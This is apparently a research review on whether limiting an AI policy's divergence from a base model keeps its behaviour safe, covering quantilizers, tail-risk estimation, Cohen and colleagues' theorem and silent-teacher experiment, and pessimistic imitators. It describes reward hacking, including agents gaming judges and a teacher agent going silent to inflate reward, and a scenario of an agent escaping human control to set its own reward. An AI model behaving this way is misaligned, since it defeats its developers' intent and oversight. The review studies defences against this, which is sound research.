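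A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its trusted distribution. A KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow that quantilizer, but it would also allow a policy that switches off the alarms 38% of the time. KL divergence is an average of the log-ratio between the policy's probabilities and the trusted ones, so a single action can account for nearly all of it. Quantilizers and best-of-N limit the ratio for every action separately. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) covers both kinds of limit with the Rényi divergences, which range from averages like KL to the logarithm of the largest ratio. Its bound on that logarithm for best-of-N is ln N.

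A variant of best-of-N sampling may provide the benefits of a KL penalty while keeping the cap. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this variant, which picks randomly among the N samples but favours those with higher scores. The divergence between its output distribution and the best policy under a KL penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Since it still returns one of N samples, it can't make any answer more than N times as likely.

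### Probabilities too small to sample

To rely on any of these limits, a developer must know how little probability the base model gives to bad actions. Keeping the probability of a bad action below 1% requires the base model's probability for it to be below one in 10,000 with a quantilizer at q = 0.01, and below about 10⁻⁴⁶ with a KL budget of 1 nat.

Ordinary sampling can't establish probabilities this low. If 10,000 samples contain no instance of an action, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about three in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million samples without the action, and that covers only one action in one situation. Several groups have therefore looked for methods that need fewer samples.

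In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test queries to forecast the worst result in a much larger set. They estimate the probability p that each test query produces a harmful output, and convert it to a score of −ln(−ln p). Statistical theory suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to forecast the larger set.

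For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million probability of harm and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 probability. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2% and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

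Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most tests, they measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which is much easier to calculate than the total probability of all harmful answers. They report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. But the method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it doesn't cover unprecedented situations.

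Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, estimate the probability of harm for a single query. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more common. Then they sample from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

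estimate = average of [target(x)/unsafe(x)] · h(x)

Here x is an answer from the unsafe version, target(x) and unsafe(x) are its probabilities under the two models, and h(x) is 1 if a judge model classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the target, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This technique is a form of importance sampling.

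With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar results. The researchers also showed why a single answer per query isn't enough. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always took the likeliest token, but after 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

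Rewording a request could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimate was about one in eight million. When another model rephrased the question to ask for the leading method to "encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer would limit the probability of a harmful answer to about one in 80,000 for the original wording but would set no limit for the new one.

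The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which are too few to confirm a figure like one in eight million. Their method needs access to the model's internals and a judge that recognizes the harm. The researchers tested only single replies from instruction-tuned models that don't write out their reasoning, and didn't test base models or long tasks.

Two other projects used much smaller models. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimated how often models with one to four layers would output a particular token when each input token was drawn independently at random. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Importance sampling again worked best, but ARC points out that it fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language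 Models* (2026) applied rare-event methods from physics and other fields to a small model trained on children's stories, and examined unusual readability scores and improbable completions.

These methods can measure much smaller probabilities than plain sampling can, including some of those that a quantilizer needs, but nowhere near as small as 10⁻⁴⁶. A developer also has to specify the bad action before measuring its probability. That weakens one of the main attractions of using the base model as a standard, which is that it should limit harms nobody thought to list.

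### How much training still uses a KL penalty

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces the use of KL penalties with text models to Jaques and colleagues (2017), who wanted a model to keep what it had learned in pretraining while it was trained with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the penalty also limits how far training can exploit that model's mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as part of the usual RLHF method.

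Many recent recipes have dropped the KL term, especially for reasoning models, which often learn from problems with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it "a common practice" that allows less restricted updates, and reports that this caused no over-optimization or instability. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) removed it from all reinforcement learning, including RLHF. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the trained model and a reference model wouldn't both fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) used no KL term in any of its five training runs, which included software engineering and tool use.

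*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the training objective doesn't refer to that model. The policy still starts from what the model learned earlier, but nothing in the objective keeps it close to that starting point.

Other developers keep the penalty for some purposes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the predecessor of the system that dropped the penalty, added one when RLHF became unstable early and performance fell. These recipes show that a developer can train a capable model without a penalty, and that those who keep it mainly want stable training and better results. They are not enough to estimate what share of all training uses a penalty, and the leading closed laboratories publish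 few such details.

The penalty doesn't always provide stability either. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a run with β = 0.001 collapsed after about 900 steps. The researchers suggest that the penalty limits average deviation but doesn't stop individual samples from causing extreme updates. They tried only that value of β in the experiment, and a stronger penalty did stabilize a related method.

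Even when a training recipe penalizes divergence from a reference model, the reference may not be the base model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it can be a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, or even the current policy. The paper's baseline measures divergence from a recent copy of the policy in training. If the reference moves with the policy, the penalty slows change but puts no fixed limit on the total.

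The penalty strengths in use are also too low to enforce a standard of conduct. With β = 0.001, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an action's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰ under the formula for the best policy. The exact factor depends on how an algorithm scales its rewards, and training usually stops well before it reaches the best policy. But if switching off the alarms scored one point higher than anything else, this penalty would do almost nothing to discourage it.

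## How an optimizer exploits the imitator's uncertainty

A system trained to earn reward, with a KL budget limiting how far it can diverge from a base model, can behave badly even if the base model predicts people well and people behave well. Training favors whatever earns the most reward, so it can find the rare cases in which the base model gives a bad action more probability than any person would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the KL budget does little to stop this in new situations when the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. They also ran an experiment to test whether a real language model has a similar weakness.

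### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose a coin has tails on both sides, and an imitator learns to predict it from past flips. The imitator can't rule out heads, so it gives heads a probability of 0.5%. An agent then copies the imitator exactly.

KL(agent ‖ imitator) = 0

KL(coin ‖ imitator) = ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005 nats

KL(agent ‖ coin) = ∞

The last divergence is infinite because the coin never lands on heads. Cohen and colleagues use coins like these to prove that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B.

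The problem also arises when the divergence is finite. Suppose one night manager in a billion would switch off the warehouse's fire alarms, the imitator gives this a probability of one in a thousand, and an agent always switches them off. The managers' divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats and the agent's is 6.9, but the agent's divergence from the managers is 20.7. A limit of 7 nats on divergence from the imitator would let the agent switch off the alarms every night, while the same limit on divergence from the managers would let it do so on at most 37% of nights.

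### Theorem 1

The coin example shows that an agent can be close to an imitator without being close to a person. Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the KL divergence an agent needs to get nearly the best possible score.

Let U be a score between 0 and 1 for everything that happens up to the end of the agent's life. Let ξ be the ideal imitator, which the agent also uses to predict the consequences of its actions. The history so far is x, and E is an event that has just occurred for the first time. Choose any target v below the best score the agent can expect from here. Then some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

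KL(π ‖ ξ) < [K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(x)) + d] · ln 2 nats

Each K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the item in brackets. The proof uses a twin hypothesis that predicts normally until E and then maximizes U, and each term is the length of a component the twin must contain.

| Term | What the twin needs it for | How long it is |
|---|---|---|
| K(U) | Calculating the score | Very short if the score is a sum of rewards |
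| K(E) | Recognizing the event | Short for a simple event |
| K(v·ξ(x)) | Knowing when to stop searching for a better policy | Short if we choose v well |
| d | Running the search, with Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements | A small constant |

The third term is the number of bits needed to write down the target score v multiplied by ξ(x), the probability of the history. The twin searches for a good policy and must stop when it finds one that beats the target. It can only estimate scores multiplied by ξ(x), so the target must be multiplied by ξ(x) too. We can choose v so that v·ξ(x) is a power of two, which takes few bits to write down. Some power of two always gives a target of at least half the best score, and each extra bit of precision halves the maximum shortfall. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off between keeping the number simple and setting the target close to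 the optimum.

If the four terms add up to 100 bits, the bound is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats. This follows from the proof, which gives the twins a total weight of more than 2⁻ᴰ when the terms add up to D bits, and −ln(2⁻ᴰ) is D × ln 2. The 2024 version of the paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which would give 144 nats with natural logarithms. The printed bound is true but about twice as large as it needs to be.

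The bound covers the rest of the agent's life, however long. Over a million tokens, 69 nats averages about 0.00007 nats per token, so a per-token limit that looks strict could still allow the policy.

### Why more data doesn't help

The bound does not depend on the imitator's accuracy or the number of demonstrations, because the twin and the original program predict all of those demonstrations equally well. It also stays the same if the demonstrator would never do what the policy does.

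More data can raise the bound only indirectly. The simplest events that have yet to occur become harder to describe, but extremely slowly. A longer history also has a lower probability, so the power of two in the third term needs a larger exponent. That exponent takes about 20 bits to write if the history's probability is 2 to the minus one million, and about 40 bits if it is 2 to the minus one trillion. A million times as much data would therefore add about 20 bits, or roughly 14 nats, to the bound.

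The agent can also wait for a simple new event before diverging from the imitator. Its total divergence is the divergence up to a given moment plus the expected divergence afterwards, so copying the imitator until the event leaves its whole divergence budget unused. Cohen and colleagues point out that this strategy is valid whenever the task isn't urgent.

Theorem 1 proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The result is also alarming only if earning near-maximum reward involves dangerous behavior. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could keep its reward near the maximum permanently only by escaping human control and setting the reward itself. They call this situation fairly plausible. An agent with the same small divergence from the imitator could be harmless if its best strategy were harmless.

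### Total variation distance

Total variation distance, the most obvious alternative to KL divergence, does worse. It is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of outcomes. If no manager ever switches off the alarms, a limit of 0.1 still lets an agent switch them off on 10% of nights. Any finite limit on KL divergence would prevent this completely, as long as the reference policy also gave the action a probability of zero.

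Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximizes its expected score under a limit on total variation distance from a reference, it raises the probability of only the highest-scoring actions. If it raised the probability of a second-best action, it could improve its score by moving some of that added probability to the best action, without increasing the distance. So if the highest-scoring actions are dangerous, all the added probability goes to dangerous actions, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

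### The silent teacher

To test the argument on a real model, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model from 2023. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and an agent trained with reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines. After each reply, a small model, DistilBERT, scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference for the KL budget.

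The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, the usual method, but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward swamped the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a limit into the policy. For each token, a network chose how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the network's preferred distribution with Mixtral's:

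policy = α · preferred + (1 − α) · Mixtral

The program searched for the value of α that gave the chosen divergence. After each token, it subtracted ln(policy/Mixtral) for that token from the budget. During the first half of training, the total budget rose gradually from zero to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher usually led to an empty reply from the student, which DistilBERT scored as neutral, or 0.5. This produces a high total reward because empty exchanges are short, so more of them fit in an episode. If a silent exchange took 8 tokens and a friendly one took 64, an episode would have room for 32 silent exchanges, scoring 16 points in total, or four friendly ones, scoring at most 4. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges.

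Most of the divergence came in the first few responses, and continuing the silence added little. A limit of 10 nats was too little for the agent to change the spacing or make the student's replies reliably empty. The agent still used nearly all of the 10 nats to move towards silence, with moderate success.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the more heavily optimized teacher, with 95% confidence intervals.

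| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Mixtral therefore won 88.7% of the comparisons with the 20-nat teacher on quality. The reward had gone up while the teaching got worse.

The effect persisted in longer conversations. The researchers retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence from Mixtral allowed per token. The teacher still gave empty responses about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

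### One conversation in 22,000

A bad result within a KL budget may not come from an error in the imitator, since real teachers might sometimes be silent too. Cohen and colleagues address this with a rough calculation. A policy that always does something that happens in one conversation in 22,000 has a divergence of about 10 nats from the data. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If so, Mixtral overestimates how often people respond with silence, and the 10-nat agent is further from the people who wrote the data than from Mixtral.

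This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted silent teachers in Mixtral's training data, which may include blank templates and damaged transcripts. The figure of one in 22,000 also assumes an agent that is always silent, and the 10-nat agent wasn't. If it fell silent in half of its episodes, the argument would work only if silence occurred in fewer than about one conversation in two billion. The 20-nat agent was silent more consistently, but because its budget was larger, silence would have to be rarer than one in 485 million even if the agent were always silent.

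The experiment shows that an optimizer can easily push a base model into a simple, unhelpful pattern. It gives much weaker evidence that people follow the pattern less often than the model predicts. A direct test of that second claim would compare the probability Mixtral assigns to a silent teacher with how often teachers are silent in a large set of similar transcripts.

### Objections to the experiment and the theory

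A conversation between a teacher and a student is not unprecedented. No new event triggered the silence, unlike in Theorem 1, where the event E is the trigger. The agent's own behaviour did make the transcript increasingly strange, and the experiment may be better evidence about that process than about new events in the world.

Repetition could also explain the low penalty for continuing. Like the network in Pipis and colleagues' mazes, Mixtral may have become more certain of the pattern each time it was repeated. A model would also do this if it had only learned from web text that repeated patterns tend to continue, so the experiment doesn't show whether a preference for short programs was involved.

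The theory also predicts that high-scoring behaviour has a short description, because "maximize this score" is a short instruction. Silence is probably close to the best strategy in the experiment, but it would be simple whatever the score rewarded, because it is just an empty line. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't verified this part of the argument. They say that the rest appeared in practice, and that both Mixtral and the training process were too weak to test the theory directly.

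They also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent earned much less reward than the others. The remaining results therefore describe agents that found the exploit, so we can't use them to estimate how often training finds it. This limitation matters less for a safety guarantee, which should hold for successful optimizers too.

The ideal imitator in Theorem 1 can't be computed, and the authors mainly respond that it represents extremely careful reasoning. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds some support for this kind of model. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using Solomonoff induction, and describes it as an idealization of large networks' preference for simplicity, citing evidence that includes Mingard and colleagues' work on small networks. But we can't infer from a general preference for simple functions how much probability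 a particular network assigns to a particular odd action.

Ebtekar and Cohen also make the idea of a simple new event more precise. They measure the novelty of a moment by the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and stops at that moment. The shorter the program, the newer the moment. This helps to define the moments at which a twin could change its behaviour with only a small addition to the length of its program.

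Readers of the paper have also raised a more practical objection, that the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" stops being useful when we want an AI to do something no person could do. Cohen and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that a KL limit could hold back a superhuman system. A related dispute is over which can be extended further into new situations, rewards or normal behaviour. We might happily reward an AI for curing malaria, even if no person would have tried many of the steps. But anyone who relies on the reward in this way has to trust it in the cases where the reference gives no guidance.

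Another suggestion is to check behaviour at several scales, for example by penalizing unusual summaries of a conversation as well as unusual tokens. Summarizing cannot increase the KL divergence, so a 10-nat limit on the full text already limits the summary to 10 nats, even though a summary of the teacher's behaviour would look odd. A second limit on the summary would help only if it were stricter or used a better reference.

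### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have replicated the teacher experiment on a newer base model. Several later studies have examined reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, and whether KL penalties help. Their results are mostly discouraging.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to get high scores from a judge model made from Qwen3-14B. They used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, to check whether the answers were improving. As training went on, the scores given by the first judge rose while those given by gpt-oss-120b began to fall. They left out the KL penalty by default because they hadn't seen it improve performance. They also started from an instruction-tuned model, so their work doesn't test a base model's predictions of people.

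*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a different method, which favours solutions where small changes to the network have little effect on the reward. This method did better than a KL penalty across a range of experiments and prevented a model from hacking the judge that graded its answers to mathematics problems.

A strong KL penalty can also prevent useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a model trained without the penalty exploited the grader 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. Increasing the penalty suppressed this, but mostly by keeping the model from changing, so its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

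*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains why a KL penalty may fail to distinguish good answers from exploits. Suppose a grader gives full marks to both honest solutions and hacks. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the base model's probability of each by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The penalty therefore helps only if training would otherwise have increased the ratio of hacks to honest solutions. In one of the paper's experiments, training without a strong penalty reduced the share of hacks among accepted answers. Raising the penalty strength to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

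These studies show how well KL penalties work in practice. They don't test the central claim about imitators, because none of them compares the reference model's probability of a bad action with how often people take it.

The teacher experiment is also less representative of current training than it was in 2024. Cohen and colleagues describe all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularized to a predictive base policy, but many recent recipes have no KL term. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, dropped the term because such models can move far from their starting point during training, which made the restriction seem unnecessary. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to systems without a KL limit, which also lack the protection that a limit provides.

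### When the judge or the reward is at fault

Some failures look like the silent teacher but have a different cause. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while it was being trained to solve problems. The model had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, often marked as correct. In a later test on questions from many subjects, the same judge accepted the single word "Solution" about 69% of the time.

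The policy's KL divergence from its reference rose sharply during this collapse, so a developer tracking it would have had a warning, and a strict KL budget might have prevented the collapse. The silent teacher, however, stayed within its KL budget, so a monitor that checked only total divergence would have missed the problem.

A KL penalty can also fail for some rewards even when the divergence stays close to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a reward as the true value of an outcome plus an error. As the error grows, the probability of an error that large falls. The error's distribution is light-tailed if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every exponential curve.

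To raise its average reward by about 10 points, an agent can produce an error of at least 1,000 points 1% of the time, or an error of at least a million points once in 100,000 times. The table shows the KL divergence each option requires when the base model's probability of an error above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| Size of error | How often the agent produces it | Heavy tail | Light tail |
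|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 points | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the agent can make the divergence as small as it likes by producing larger errors less often. It then behaves almost exactly like the base model and gets a much higher reward, but its answers are no better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With the light tail, they prove that the agent can't gain much reward without diverging substantially from the base model. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the outcomes.

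The researchers tested whether two open reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but found none that an optimizer would gain much by exploiting. Producing the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

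These tests can't rule out rare extreme scores, because nobody can search every possible sequence. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of true value, so a light tail doesn't guarantee a good outcome. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

Catastrophic Goodhart could happen even with a reference that copied people perfectly, whereas the policy in Theorem 1 depends on the probability that an uncertain imitator assigns to odd behaviour. Limiting the size of the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but not the problem in Theorem 1, where every score already lies between 0 and 1. Catastrophic Goodhart also can't explain the silent teacher, because each reply there earned at most one point. Limiting rewards can also cause new problems. For example, a stock-trading agent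 with capped rewards has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

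## Ways to make the reference more cautious in new situations

A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses, so a bad action keeps some probability as long as one hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out predicts it. An optimizer can exploit this. In a more cautious reference, uncertainty about an action would lower its probability. Researchers have also tried training networks to fall back on a harmless action, having agents ask for help in unfamiliar situations, and penalizing unusual outcomes instead of unusual actions.

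### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely a person is to take each action. At every step it ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps a hypothesis h if

w(h | x) ≥ α · (total weight of h and all hypotheses ranked above it)

The developer chooses the threshold α. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

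| | A | B | C | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1, weight 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 2, weight 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | |
| Bayesian mixture | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

Suppose C is harmful. An agent certain to take C diverges from the mixture by only 2.4 nats, but its divergence from the pessimist is infinite, so no KL budget relative to the pessimist would allow it. The table assumes that α is at most 0.3. If α were 0.5, the imitator would drop the second hypothesis and take A 90% of the time without asking, even if that hypothesis were correct and the person would take A only 60% of the time.

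The same rule deals with twin hypotheses. When the warehouse robot orders parts, the original program gives the night manager's approval a probability of one in a million, while the twin gives it a probability of 1. If the imitator keeps both hypotheses, the lowest probability is one in a million for approval and zero for refusal, so it will almost certainly ask the manager. A refusal eliminates the twin. The imitator updates its weights only on actions that the person chose, so its own approvals can't raise the twin's odds.

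### What the guarantees require

All of this depends on the imitator keeping the true hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of ever discarding it is at most α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million, setting α to one in 100 million keeps that chance to at most 1%.

While the true hypothesis remains, the pessimist can't give any action a higher probability than the person does, because it takes the minimum over a set that includes the truth. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that

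KL(agent ‖ pessimist) ≥ KL(agent ‖ person)

Any agent within 10 nats of the pessimist is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. Theorem 1 shows that an ordinary Bayesian imitator does not provide this guarantee. The paper summarizes the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The limit can also be too strict for harmless behaviour. In the table, the pessimist's probabilities for the three actions sum to 0.7, so an agent that must always act diverges by at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, at each such choice. A budget of 10 nats would cover at most 28 such choices. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act and, ideally, ask a person. They suggest giving interrupted tasks a score of zero, so the agent has a reason to act whenever its budget allows.

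How often would it ask? If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the bound is

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Requests must become rarer, but they need not stop. If the probability of a request at step t is 1/√t, the sum of the cubed probabilities is finite, yet there will be about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and they will continue indefinitely. The bound can also be too large to be useful. With two actions, a prior weight of 1% and an α of one in 10,000, it is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

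Learning can be much faster than that. In a simulated test, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the travel agent and used an α of 10⁻¹⁴. It asked for help 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the hypotheses included the correct one, and they were few compared with all the ways a person might behave.

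The 2022 paper also proves that events that are unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts. This bound is weak too, because with the same two actions and settings, it is informative about a single step only if the person's probability of the event is below about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰⁰. The KL divergence guarantee is much more useful because it doesn't rely on this bound.

### The price of pessimism

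The proofs assume that the person's exact policy is on the list, and a developer has to estimate that policy's prior weight to choose α. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that no computer model will match a real person exactly. They think a good approximation might be enough, but they haven't proved it.

No one can run the full calculation for anything as complicated as language, and Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation an open question. In 2024, they knew of no leading language model trained this way, and no one seems to have trained one since.

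Even a perfect version would have drawbacks. The hypotheses it keeps might disagree so much that the pessimist gives every action a probability of zero. The agent would then depend on someone being available, and waiting can be dangerous in an emergency such as a warehouse fire. Staying close to human behaviour also limits what the agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues hope for performance somewhat above the human level without catastrophe, and say they have no plan for getting the best possible performance.

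The pessimistic imitator fixes the third link of the claim, that the match between model and people survives optimization. It only partly fixes the first, because its predictions can still be wrong, though only by being too low. It does not establish the second link, that likely actions are acceptable. If every plausible hypothesis predicts that managers will sign for the robot's parts, the imitator will sign too, without asking anyone.

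### Several models in place of many hypotheses

A developer could approximate the pessimist by training several models and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. That argument would be hard to make for models trained on the same web text. If they all learned from the same science fiction, they might all give high probability to the same unrealistic response to a robot that builds robots.

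Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed the closest practical method. It takes k models and a number s of them that the developer believes to be safe, without having to know which ones. The method picks a model at random, samples an answer y from it, and accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities of y) / (average of all k probabilities of y)

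If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer. With s = 1, R = 1 and the table's two hypotheses as the models, it matches the pessimist exactly. It takes A 60% of the time and B 10%, and declines the other 30%. Allowing a second try (R = 2) reduces refusals to 9% but raises the probability of A to 78%, which is more than the second hypothesis gives it.

Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling gives a harmful answer with probability at most R times the average for the s safest models. The bound holds for any definition of harm, so nobody has to list the bad actions in advance. They ran a small test with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time, but consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials. It stopped refusing to answer when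 R reached 4. Thirty trials can't rule out a failure rate of up to 12%. The tampered source was also easy to catch because it gave its own image a probability of one.

Long answers are the main obstacle. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that this overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. Suppose we take the lower of two models' probabilities for each possible next token, and these add up to 0.9 at every step. A pessimist that works token by token would then finish a 100-token answer without asking for help only about 0.003% of the time. Overlap is much easier to get when there are only a few actions to choose from, such as signing for a delivery or refusing it.

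Many ensembles avoid refusals by rescaling the combined probabilities to sum to one after each token. This would undo the pessimist's caution. In the table, the probability of A would rise from 0.60 to 0.86, and no probability would be left for asking.

Combining models token by token can also give some endings too much weight and others too little. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, gave GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for endings that were likely after both. Multiplying the two probabilities at each token gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Multiplying the probabilities of whole endings worked far better. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those from a prompt asking for someone who was both a physicist and an author, compared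 with 0.09 for the token-by-token method.

Calculating the whole-text version exactly would require summing over infinitely many texts. Chan and colleagues approximate it by extending many partial texts at once and repeatedly replacing poor candidates with copies of better ones. In their tests on ordinary text tasks, methods that look for agreement between models beat averaging. But an approximation that works well on those tasks could still be badly wrong about the probability of a one-in-a-million action.

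### Training a cautious fallback

A network that falls back on a constant prediction when its input is unfamiliar could be safer if that prediction were a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tested this with image classifiers that could decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only when confidence was above 80%.

One network learned to predict the score of each option, and then took the option with the highest predicted score. A correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, so with ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5 points on average. A network that reverts to these averages on unfamiliar inputs will therefore decline to answer. Another network was trained in the usual way to name the correct class. Because declining is never the correct class,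 this network keeps guessing on unfamiliar inputs.

On four image datasets, the two approaches scored about the same on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the score-predicting network declined to answer more often, while the ordinary classifier almost never did, and the gap between their scores grew. Kang and colleagues argue that the training objective determines what a network does on unfamiliar inputs. They don't present score prediction as the best way to decide when to answer.

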